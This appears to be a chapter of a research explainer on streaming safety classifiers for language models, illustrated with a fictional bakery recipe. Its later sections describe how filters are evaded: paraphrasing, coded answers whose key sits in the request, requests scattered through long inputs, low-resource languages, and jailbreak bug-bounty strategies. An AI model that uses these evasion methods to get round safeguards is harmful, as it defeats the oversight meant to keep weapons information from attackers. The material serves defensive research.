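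Anthropic found false positives when it ran the classifier on a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A later step that summarised several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

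The arrangement lets a company benefit from knowledge it is not allowed to see, but the company has to trust part of the result without checking it. A list that omits the classified details presumably also makes the classifier worse at recognising them. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, much of the relevant knowledge is public and scattered across specialities, so no single agency can vouch for all the labels. Developers need experts who can tell a routine laboratory step from one that removes a serious obstacle.

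### How mistakes in the rules become mistakes of the filter

A category missing from the constitution is usually missing from the training data too. If the bakery's rules cover ingredients, timing and baking but not troubleshooting, the classifier may pass an answer that explains why the rival's Millstone keeps collapsing. A classifier sometimes generalises to cases outside its rules, but the developer can't rely on this. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the constitution whenever tests reveal a weakness, and Anthropic later rewrote its biology rules for Claude Fable 5.

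Broad categories can also leave gaps. A model asked for "requests for the secret recipe" will tend to write the same obvious request many times. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives this as a reason for having 2,940 subcategories, each with its own target number of examples. With so many subcategories, some may have too few examples, and neighbouring ones may contradict each other.

A classifier trained on synthetic data can learn to rely on the generator's style instead of the content. Synthetic prompts tend to be more grammatical and explicit than real ones, so HaloGuard 1.0's developers made theirs imitate the length and tone of real prompts. The problem is worse if one model writes the safe examples and another the unsafe ones, because the classifier can then learn to tell the two models apart. Lenin and colleagues saw signs of this in an early version of their second-phase data. The share of matched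 pairs that the classifier handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 score on the public benchmarks improved by only 0.16. They attribute part of the discrepancy to the different generators, and now have the same model write both members of a pair.

Classifiers block legitimate science when their training data includes too few harmless examples that resemble hazardous ones. The rules for permitted chemistry that Sharma and colleagues published mention household products, food and high-school laboratory work, but little at research level. Their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a graduate-level one. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry, and larger classifiers did make fewer such errors. The shortage of research-level chemistry in the rules may also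 have contributed. Adding harmless examples is harder for weapons than for most subjects, because permitting more technical detail risks allowing something useful to an attacker. HaloGuard's constitution deliberately permits only a narrow range of content about these weapons.

Finally, the labels can be wrong or open to dispute. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of an intermediate model, they judged that 19.4% involved a wrong label in the benchmark and 18.1% a disagreement about policy. They used their own constitution to decide, so another developer might get different figures. Mistral had a language model check the labels in its public datasets and discarded every example where the model's label differed from the original. That removes mistakes, but it probably also removes some of the hard cases near the boundary, where a correct label is most likely to look wrong.

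## Scoring an answer while it is being written

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as soon as the guarded model produces it. A classifier that waits for the finished text can label the Millstone recipe correctly and still fail to protect it, because the rival baker has already read the flour weights and the oven temperature.

If the operator holds the whole answer back until the classifier has checked it, the user has to wait. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, while streaming lets the user start reading almost at once. Sharma and colleagues therefore set out to build classifiers that would preserve streaming and not delay the first token. Holding answers back also wastes computation, because the guarded model has to finish even the answers that the filter then blocks.

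Running an ordinary classifier repeatedly on a growing answer takes a lot of computation. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba simulated this by resubmitting everything written so far after every 32 tokens. At that rate, a 960-token answer requires 30 checks and 14,880 tokens of reading, more than 15 times the answer's length. The team's streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads each token once and keeps its intermediate results, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length. HaloGuard 2.0 works in a similar way. Lenin and colleagues report that it takes 23.7 milliseconds to score one new token in each of 64 simultaneous answers. It scores each token while the guarded model writes the next, so it delays the answer only if scoring takes longer than writing.

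Some systems hold back only a little text at a time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with a one-sentence buffer. While the guarded model writes the third sentence, the filter checks the second and the user reads the first. Across five benchmarks, the filter caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones, though on one benchmark it wrongly flagged 15.2%.

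### Predicting the whole from a part

The output classifier in the first Constitutional Classifiers system is a language model with an added layer that produces a harmfulness score at every token. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from each prefix (the text up to a given token) whether the full text would be harmful. For each training text, they minimised the loss

L = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

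where

- T is the number of tokens in the text;
- y is the label of the full text, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not;
- p_k is the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, of the probability that the full text is harmful;
- BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log p_k when y = 1 and −log(1 − p_k) when y = 0;
- L_next is the usual training loss of a language model, which measures how badly it predicts each next token;
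- λ is a constant that sets the weight of this next-token term.

If the text is harmful, a score of 0.9 at some token adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. The next-token term acts as a regulariser, discouraging the classifier from fitting the labels so closely that it degrades its existing model of language.

Every prefix receives the label of the full text, even if the prefix contains nothing harmful. The permitted and restricted answers about the Millstone in the previous section begin with the same sentence about a rye starter and a long, cold fermentation. After that sentence, the classifier cannot tell the two answers apart, although one is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". The loss is lowest when its score equals the share of training answers with this opening that turn out to be harmful, so if 30% of them go on to give the recipe, the best score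 is 0.3. The score therefore estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and it can rise before any harmful content appears.

The researchers considered two ways to obtain p_k. The simpler one uses s_k, the classifier's raw score at token k. The other uses the cumulative maximum, which is the highest raw score so far. If the first three raw scores are 0.10, 0.72 and 0.65, the cumulative maximum at the third token is 0.72. With a plain threshold, both methods would stop the answer at the same token, because the maximum first crosses the threshold when a raw score does.

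What the classifier learns depends on whether the training loss uses raw scores or the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.72 at one token and 0.10 at each of the next hundred. A loss based on raw scores includes the large penalty for the 0.72 only once, while a loss based on the cumulative maximum includes it again at each of the hundred later tokens. The cumulative maximum is closer to how the filter works in practice, since one high score ends the answer and the system can't undo the decision.

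The cumulative maximum worked better in the end, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token so far receives a training signal. Sharma and colleagues combined the two:

p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k)

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier learns from every token at first and from the cumulative maximum later.

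### The ambiguous prefix

An answer that begins "To bake the Millstone, you would first need" might continue with "the bakery's permission", a general account of rye baking, or 600 g of flour. If the filter stops the answer at this point, it may cut off a harmless one, but if it waits, the user may see the quantities.

Lenin and colleagues describe two errors that streaming adds to the usual false positives and false negatives. The filter can stop an answer partway through that would have stayed safe, or it can stop a harmful answer only after the user has seen the harmful part. An ordinary accuracy test counts the second case as a success because the filter flagged a harmful answer.

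A streaming filter also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers would trigger the filter. Scores at neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but long answers are still more likely to cause a false alarm than short ones. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming filters block too much sensitive but harmless material and are less reliable against jailbreaks because they can't see the text that comes next.

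In many ordinary cases, though, a classifier can judge an answer fairly well from its beginning. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, trained five classifiers on full answers and tested them on partial ones. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Given the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on the full text. For four of the five, most of the improvement from reading the answer came from the first 10%.

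This is plausible because a model often refuses or agrees in its opening words. It is weaker evidence about an answer that discusses the history of rye bread for three paragraphs and then gives the Millstone recipe. A filter for weapons information has to handle such answers, and training it to do so requires labels that show where the harmful part begins.

### Labels for the start of harm

An answer's onset is the point at which it becomes harmful. A developer who knows the onset can turn one label for the whole answer into a label for each token, marking tokens before the onset as safe and the rest as unsafe. In the restricted Millstone answer, the opening sentence would count as safe and the onset would come at the flour weight.

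The Qwen team estimated onsets for answers that already had an overall label. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models wrote possible continuations, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judged the results. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were rated unsafe or "controversial", the team's label for borderline content. But a model that readily gives harmful answers may produce them from an innocent opening, so this step alone would place many onsets too early. The team therefore had another language model judge only the text in the prefix. They set the onset at the first token where both tests flagged the prefix.

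To check the timing of the flags, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each test answer. The team chose sentences because people often disagree about individual tokens, and it discarded answers on which the annotators still disagreed. In nearly 86% of the remaining 813 answers, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell in the marked sentence. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder to screen. In a separate set of 569 such answers, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time. On general safety benchmarks, the streaming version scored about two points lower than the full-response version, a fairly small drop for a classifier that decides early.

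HaloGuard 2.0's developers used two methods to label where unsafe content begins in an answer. For the first phase of training, a language model acting as a judge quoted the earliest unsafe passage, and a program located the quotation in the text. If two judges disagreed, the developers left the answer out of the loss. For the second phase, they generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately and joined them, so they knew the exact onset. Because the classifier has to learn when to act, they gave the 16 tokens on either side of the onset five times as much weight as other tokens in the first phase and three times as much in the second.

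Constructed onsets are more precise than estimated ones, but the texts may be less natural. A generator could switch from a harmless overview to a recipe more abruptly than a real model would. An exact position also doesn't settle what counts as harmful. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between analytical detail and a usable procedure is sometimes open to dispute.

### Deciding when to stop

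The classifier produces a series of scores, and a separate rule uses them to decide whether to stop the answer. The simplest rule stops it at the first score above a threshold, even if that score is a stray spike. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes a rule called Delay-k, which waits until the classifier has marked k tokens as harmful. With a larger k, stray spikes are less likely to stop the answer, but the user sees more text before a harmful answer is stopped. Qwen3Guard-Stream instead requires two flagged tokens in a row.

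HaloGuard 2.0 stops if one score is at least 0.975 or if two consecutive scores are both at least 0.70. With p_t as the score at token t, the rule fires at the first t for which

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70.

For example, suppose the first five tokens of an answer score 0.10, 0.72, 0.65, 0.74 and 0.81:

| Token | Score | Plain threshold of 0.70 | HaloGuard 2.0's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
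| 1 | 0.10 | continue | continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | stop | continue |
| 3 | 0.65 | – | continue |
| 4 | 0.74 | – | continue |
| 5 | 0.81 | – | stop |

HaloGuard's rule does not fire at the second token, because the 0.72 follows a score of only 0.10. It does not fire at the fourth either, because that score also follows a low one. It fires at the fifth, the first high score that comes directly after another high score. Delay-k with k = 2 and the same cut-off of 0.70 would stop at the fourth token, since its two high scores need not be adjacent. HaloGuard's rule avoided a false positive if the answer was harmless and the scores would have fallen again after the second token. But if the second token was already harmful, three more tokens appeared before the rule fired.

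The higher threshold is meant to catch very short answers. If a user asks how long the Millstone ferments, "14 hours" gives away part of the recipe in a few tokens. A rule that needs a long run of high scores can't stop that answer. Such a rule can still do well on benchmarks, where most unsafe answers are long, so Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that could fire on an answer of one to three tokens. Their multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

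They chose the two thresholds by trying many combinations on the same benchmarks they used to report results. To measure how much this inflated the scores, they repeated the search on half of each benchmark and tested the chosen rule on the other half. The average F1 score fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. They also used the same rule for every benchmark, because an operator can't know in advance what kind of text will arrive. Separate thresholds for each benchmark would have raised the average by about three points.

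### The prompt shortcut

A classifier can produce a score at every token even if the answer barely affects that score. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. In the bakery example, both answers to a request for the Millstone recipe might begin by introducing rye bread, but only one would go on to give the quantities. To get a pair right, the classifier had to stop the harmful answer and let the safe one finish.

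The classifier from the first phase of training correctly stopped only the harmful answer in just 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe answer, which would probably have happened occasionally if it had been scoring the answers themselves but scoring them badly. On the harmful answers, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. These results suggest that it was mostly reacting to the prompt, which both answers shared.

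The cause was the first-phase training data, in which 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from their first token. The classifier could therefore reduce its loss by recognising prompts that tended to get harmful answers and raising its score immediately. Few of the unsafe answers started safely and became harmful later, so the classifier had little training in keeping its score low until harmful text appeared.

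The prompt is a poor guide to whether the answer will be harmful. Mishra and colleagues had seven openly available models respond to about 6,000 prompts, and a language model judged whether each response complied with a malicious request. The prompt's original label matched the response's label in only 50.46% of the 41,944 pairs. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% got a harmful response from at least one model, and only 18 prompts got one from all seven.

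The disagreement partly reflects different definitions. In two of the four prompt collections, "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not lead to harmful content. A comparison of the trained classifiers avoids this difference because it uses only the response labels. For four of the five classifiers, 46–49% of flagged exchanges were unsafe when the classifier saw only the prompt, and 58–64% were unsafe when it also saw the response. But the classifiers were trained on prompts and responses together, and one trained only on prompts might have done better when given the prompt alone.

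To correct HaloGuard, its developers trained a copy of the first-phase classifier on the 106,043 additional answers described in the previous section. These included both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, so the prompt gave no clue to whether an answer was safe, and 51.2% of the unsafe answers began with a safe passage. The developers then averaged the copy's parameters with the original's to make the released model. The average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%, from 1,465 to 912. The largest gains came on the two benchmarks with many safe answers to harmful-sounding prompts, as one would expect if judging answers by their prompts had caused many of the errors.

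But averaging the two models restored some of the old behaviour. In an earlier round of development, the corrected classifier alone detected 72.6% of the harmful passages that began partway through an answer, while the average detected 47.6%. The average had the better F1 score, 81.0 against 76.3, because most harmful answers in the benchmarks can be detected without identifying where the harm begins. An operator worried about hazardous instructions late in an answer might reasonably prefer the corrected classifier alone, despite its lower F1 score. The released model also missed 30.1% of the harmful answers in the WildGuardTest benchmark, slightly more than the first-phase classifier did.

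Fast detection can be misleading for the same reason. Yu and colleagues count any flag in the first two sentences of an unsafe answer as a success, even if the harmful part begins later. A classifier that judged only the prompt could score well on that measure. Their filter probably doesn't judge only the prompt, since it wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the safe answers on the two benchmarks where HaloGuard's shortcut had been most damaging. Matched pairs would test this more directly.

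### Streaming without token labels

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, propose a way to avoid token labels altogether. They argue that a classifier built to judge finished answers must already register signs of harm as it reads, even though it reports only a final verdict. NExT-Guard reads those signs from the classifier's internal states. (An activation probe, by contrast, reads the states of the guarded model.)

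To do this, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks an internal state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers take a collection of whole texts with safe or unsafe labels and record the strongest activation of each feature in each text. They then give feature j the weight

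d_j = (mean over unsafe texts − mean over safe texts) / (standard deviation over unsafe texts + standard deviation over safe texts)

A feature gets a high weight if it is consistently stronger in unsafe texts than in safe ones. NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest weights. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its weight, adds the results and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. For the Millstone, a feature that responds to exact baking quantities might get a high weight, while one that responds to any mention of bread would not, as long as the safe texts also discussed bread.

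In the researchers' own tests, NExT-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of model answers, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. That lead came from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where the scores were 88.8 and 63.7. The two were almost equal on the second benchmark, and Qwen3Guard-Stream was ahead by 3.4 points on the third. The results show that streaming without token labels can work, but not that it generally works better. The researchers also tested the method mainly on Qwen models.

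Fang and colleagues compared when the filters intervened in 300 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe token. NExT-Guard's interventions followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks, while the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model tended to stop answers earlier. This seems to conflict with the Qwen team's finding that the first flag usually falls in the right sentence, but the two tests used different answers, and a flag at the start of the right sentence can still come before the first unsafe word. Each team also tested its own system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

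### From the flag to the stop

Even a well-timed flag protects nothing until the system stops sending text. The amount of harmful text that reaches the user is roughly

(tokens from onset to flag) + (tokens from flag to stop) − (tokens held in the buffer)

or zero if the result is negative. If the classifier flags the Millstone recipe ten tokens after the onset and the system stops at once, a 20-token buffer keeps all of it from the user. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer of this kind for operators who can't accept any leakage on the most serious subjects.

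The implementation error in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which paid invited participants to look for jailbreaks, affected the second term. With its delay of up to 128 tokens, the same 20-token buffer would still let as many as 118 tokens of the recipe reach the rival. The whole restricted answer in the previous section, including the flour weights, fermentation time and oven temperature, is shorter than that. Measuring the classifier's accuracy would not have exposed the error, because the classifier's decision was correct. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need to red-team the deployed system as well as the classifier.

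## Paraphrase, coded wording and missing context

A filter can only stop a recipe it recognises, and there are many ways to write the same recipe. An ordinary paraphrase of the Millstone recipe uses different words from the training examples, but a reader could still bake the loaf from it. If the wording is disguised, the answer's real meaning is clear only to someone who has also seen the question. A user can also scatter a request through a long message so that no single passage contains a forbidden request.

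More training examples help a filter catch paraphrased content, but they help less with disguised content, because the filter may not have the information it needs to recognize it. Anthropic therefore changed the input to its classifier.

### Ordinary paraphrase

A classifier's measured error rate applies to texts like those in its tests. If the texts it screens in use are systematically different (distribution shift), it may make more errors. Suppose every harmful example in the training data gives the Millstone recipe as numbered steps. The classifier may learn to associate harm partly with numbered steps, and then give a low score to a chatty letter between two bakers that contains the same weights and times.

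Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured this effect in six openly available filters: two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A language model reworded a set of answers, and the researchers kept the versions that the same model judged to have the same meaning. Among answers that a filter had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that the filter rated safe. Among answers that it had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had one that it rated unsafe.

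These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical answer, because an answer counted as flipped if any one of its rewordings changed the label. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 7% chance of doing so, about half of all answers would count as flipped. That is a fair measure against an attacker who can keep trying, but not for a user who writes one version. The judge used to decide whether a rewording kept the same meaning was also unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, human raters agreed with only 64% of the matches it accepted, or about 92% if it accepted only those it rated as nearly certain. Some flips may therefore have been correct responses to a changed meaning. The answers came from a dataset about hate speech, and results could differ for technical instructions.

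The effect of an unfamiliar style is easier to see in the safe answers. Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten as legal prose, melodrama, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. The table gives the percentage of confidently safe answers with at least one version that the filter flagged as unsafe. The last column shows this percentage after extra training on ordinary paraphrases.

| Filter (billions of parameters) | Ordinary rewording | Unusual style | Unusual style, after training |
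|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 0.25 | 6.47 | 10.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 0.80 | 13.26 | 17.04 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8) | 0.06 | 18.90 | 26.85 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2) | 0.77 | 49.44 | 30.29 |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 0.58 | 9.69 | 3.97 |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 0.49 | 11.52 | 10.18 |

Before the extra training, every filter flagged far more harmless answers when they were written in an unusual style. Distribution shift can therefore cause false positives as well as false negatives.

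### What more paraphrases can repair

Adding paraphrases to the training data, a form of augmentation, brings more ways of saying the same thing into the range the classifier knows. Pinneri and Louizos used paraphrases without any human labels. For each group of n equivalent answers, they chose a common target score t and trained the filter to reduce

L = (1/n) · Σ |p_i − t|

where p_i is the filter's safety score for version i. The loss is zero when all versions get the target score.

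However, a filter can be consistent without being accurate, for example by rating everything safe. When the researchers used the average score as the target, flips became rarer, but the filters' scores drifted upwards and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell slightly. The researchers got better results with a target that leaned towards the less safe scores unless only a few outliers were low. The average flip rate fell by 45–81%, depending on the filter, and accuracy rose slightly in five of the six filters.

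The improvement from training on paraphrases carried over only partly to the unusual styles. Verdicts on unsafe answers flipped less often in all six filters, but three filters flagged more safe answers than before, as the table shows.

A larger classifier may help with transformations that are absent from the training data. Sharma and colleagues tested input classifiers of five sizes on attacks that used such transformations, and the larger ones lost less performance. A plausible explanation is that a larger language model has learned more ways to express an idea before anyone trains it to classify. Larger classifiers also cost more to run.

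Augmentation also assumes that a rewording keeps its label, which isn't always true. Changing "How is the Millstone made?" to "How is rye bread made?" makes the question more innocent but also changes its meaning. In the bug-bounty programme run by Sharma and colleagues, rewording harmful questions as innocuous ones was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports. The researchers believe that many of the resulting answers scored well with the automated grader but were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers. In those cases, the grader's score was wrong, and the filter may have been right to let the answer through.

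For their own automated tests, they compared the answer to each altered question with the answer to the original, and dropped the altered question if the two answers had too little in common.

### When the key is in the question

A user can also ask the model to answer in coded wording. If the rival baker tells the model to call the flour, the starter and the oven by the names of garden tools, the model can return the Millstone recipe as a plausible note about gardening. No classifier that reads only the note can tell it from a real gardening note.

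An answer-only classifier computes some function f(a) of the answer a. If the same answer appears in two conversations, it gets the same score in both, even if it is harmless in one and a recipe in the other. The best possible score is

f(a) = P(harmful | a)

which is the share of conversations containing that answer in which it is harmful. If a thousand gardeners receive the note for every rival baker, the best score is about 0.001. A larger classifier or more training data can't improve on this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

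Real disguises are rarely this complete. A gardening note with a 14-hour wait at 8 °C and 55 minutes at 230 °C would look odd. Cunningham and colleagues note that many of the disguises people use can be understood without seeing the question, so a classifier could learn to recognise those from examples, as it does with paraphrases.

Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers had some protection against coded wording. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up coded communication, or to obscure the answer so that nobody could understand it without the request. But the input classifier received only the request, which contained the key to the code, and the output classifier received only the coded answer. Each could look harmless alone, for example if the key resembled a word game and the answer resembled gardening advice. Anthropic's *Next-generation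 Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later research, attributes part of the system's vulnerability to judging requests and answers separately.

Other moderation systems have a similar limitation. *RealHarm* (2025) tested ten of them on failures of deployed language models. Some couldn't take a full conversation as input, so the researchers had to test them one message at a time. Such a system would miss a key the user gave in an earlier message.

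### Requests scattered through a long text

An input classifier receives every word of a scattered request, but it has to recognise that some of those words belong together. The model it guards can write out the pieces and then join them. The input classifier that Sharma and colleagues built outputs only a single token, so it can't write out intermediate steps, which probably makes the task harder.

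Message length is a poor warning sign. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and outputs about 600. A filter that treated long inputs as suspicious would flag people who had only pasted in a report or a computer program.

Cunningham and colleagues call these attempts reconstruction attacks, because the guarded model reconstructs the request from its fragments. Attackers could add a disguised answer when they also needed to get past the output classifier. (Spreading a task over several conversations is a separate problem, because then even the full text of one conversation is incomplete.)

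### The exchange classifier

The exchange classifier judges the whole conversation instead of judging the request and the answer separately. It first reads the request alone, as an input classifier does. While the guarded model writes its answer, the exchange classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the request and the answer so far. It can therefore connect the rival baker's list of garden tools with the note that uses them.

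This also helps with requests scattered over many pages. The guarded model often assembles the fragments at the start of its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable at this point, because the assembled text resembled the ciphers that input classifiers were already trained to block.

The guarded model can write in a code only if the code was given in the conversation or learned in training. An exchange classifier reads the same conversation, so its input includes any key the user supplied. In principle, this removes the limit on answer-only classifiers, which don't receive that key.

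A classifier that has the key may still be unable to decode the text. Operators want the classifier to cost less to run than the model it guards, so it is usually less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguised text that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. A classifier built on the smaller model might have the same difficulty. It could treat any text it can't interpret as suspicious, but it would then also flag some legitimate users who have unusual notation or file formats.

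### Why it cost more

Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, the exchange classifier saves its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch. This technique, called prompt caching, would reduce the number of tokens processed for the average Claude.ai exchange, scored every 32 tokens, from about 373,000 to about 20,000.

Even with caching, the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to using a larger model to read the answers. The earlier pair used a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 for the request and a smaller model for the answer, while the new system used the Haiku-based classifier for both.

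The 50% applies to the compute used by the classifiers, not by the whole service. Sharma and colleagues had estimated that an earlier version of the pair added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. A 50% increase would raise that to roughly 36%, though the proportion depends on which model the classifiers guard. Anthropic later reduced the added compute sharply by using lightweight checks to decide which exchanges needed full screening.

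Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier by giving their standard input classifier the answer as well, without any special training. In tests by human attackers, this more than halved the number of serious vulnerabilities found per attempt. The new setup also used a larger model to read the answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

### What disguise costs the attacker

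Disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% or 49% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both methods that Cunningham and colleagues tried split up the request and disguised the answer.

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored about seven percentage points above that under the first method and 24 points above it under the second, or about 15% and 49% of its normal lead over guessing. The gap worries the researchers because attackers can try many methods and keep those that damage the answers least.

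Neither method tested put the key to the answer in the question, so the scores don't show how much a code of that kind would reduce a model's performance. The scores also come from harmless exam questions, and the loss in performance might be larger or smaller on a laboratory procedure.

Poor answers may also be easier for the filter to catch. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that their output classifiers did better on answers to unfamiliar attacks than to familiar ones. They suggest that some of the unfamiliar attacks made the guarded model less capable, and that its poorer answers looked more suspicious. If attackers find disguises that preserve the quality of the answers, the filter may lose this advantage too.

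### Will the penalty shrink?

Earlier evidence suggested that better models would not reduce the penalty. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when someone gets past its safeguards:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

By this measure, the two methods tested on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of 56% and 34%. Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, whose answers could be marked objectively, then used eight known attacks to get past the refusals. They measured accuracy only on the questions the model answered. Some attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, but one reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on the Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters as on the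 one with 8 billion.

Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, found the opposite a year later. They tested 28 attacks on Claude models of increasing capability, using five sets of biology and general science questions. Performance fell by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Much of the difference came from attacks that disguised the text, because the weaker models often failed to decode the question.

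Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. The Llama models belong to one generation, and even the largest is much less capable than Opus 4.6. Some of the attacks that reduced performance most in the earlier study had another language model rewrite the prompt, which may have removed or distorted information that no guarded model could recover. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each attack, as a determined user would.

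The newer result is probably the better guide to current models, though it comes from one model family and harmless questions. Most of the 28 attacks failed to get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes attacks that don't work. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

The penalty may last longest in tasks that require a lot of reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on an agentic task.

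Even a small loss can matter in a long procedure. Suppose a novice needs correct answers to 20 independent questions. If the model is normally right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 12%. A 7.7% loss would reduce accuracy to about 83% and that chance to about 2.4%. However, a novice can recover from some errors by asking more questions, as Sharma and colleagues point out about a similar calculation. The loss hinders an expert who needs only one missing fact even less, because the strongest models lose almost nothing on recall.

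## Low-resource languages

A rival baker could also ask for the Millstone recipe in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. Unlike the coded gardening note, the answer would be plain to anyone who reads Hausa, but a filter trained mostly on English may not recognise it as a recipe. Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning one in which developers have little text for training models and classifiers.

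### Why a filter can be weaker in some languages

A classifier's ability to process each language comes from the language model that its developers fine-tuned. If that model was trained on a lot of French text, English examples of harmful text can also teach the classifier to recognise the same content in French. The English examples help less with Hausa if the model's training data contained very little of it.

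Tokenisation adds to the problem. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into fragments. When most of the text used to build it is English, a Hausa word may become several fragments that mean little on their own. The extra fragments also reduce how much text fits in a classifier's input. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, that limit covers only a third as much content.

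Developers often write the rules and label the examples in English, then translate the examples. A translated recipe may be correct but still differ from what a Hausa-speaking baker would write, since she might switch to English for the oven settings. Each training example for the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 uses only one language, and Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that this version only partly covers text that mixes languages.

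A classifier that can tell a hazardous recipe in Hausa from harmless Hausa text about bread can still fail if the operator chose its threshold using English traffic. Suppose the recipe scores 0.9 in English and 0.6 in Hausa, while harmless text scores 0.1 in both. A threshold of 0.7 blocks the recipe only in English. Another classifier might give high scores to any unfamiliar text, and the same threshold would then block harmless Hausa text.

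### The model's refusals are a separate problem

Two early studies of this weakness, Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) and Deng and colleagues' *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), tested the guarded model's own refusals rather than a separate filter. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that safeguards leave low-resource languages exposed. But a filter may catch a Hausa answer that the model should have refused, or miss one even if the model's refusals work well in Hausa.

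Some models now respond almost as safely in African languages as in English. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful and harmless prompts in ten African languages and in English, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses. On handling safety and risk, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Meta's older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. OpenAI also makes the grader, which may have raised Luna's scores but would not explain the small gap between its scores in African languages and English.

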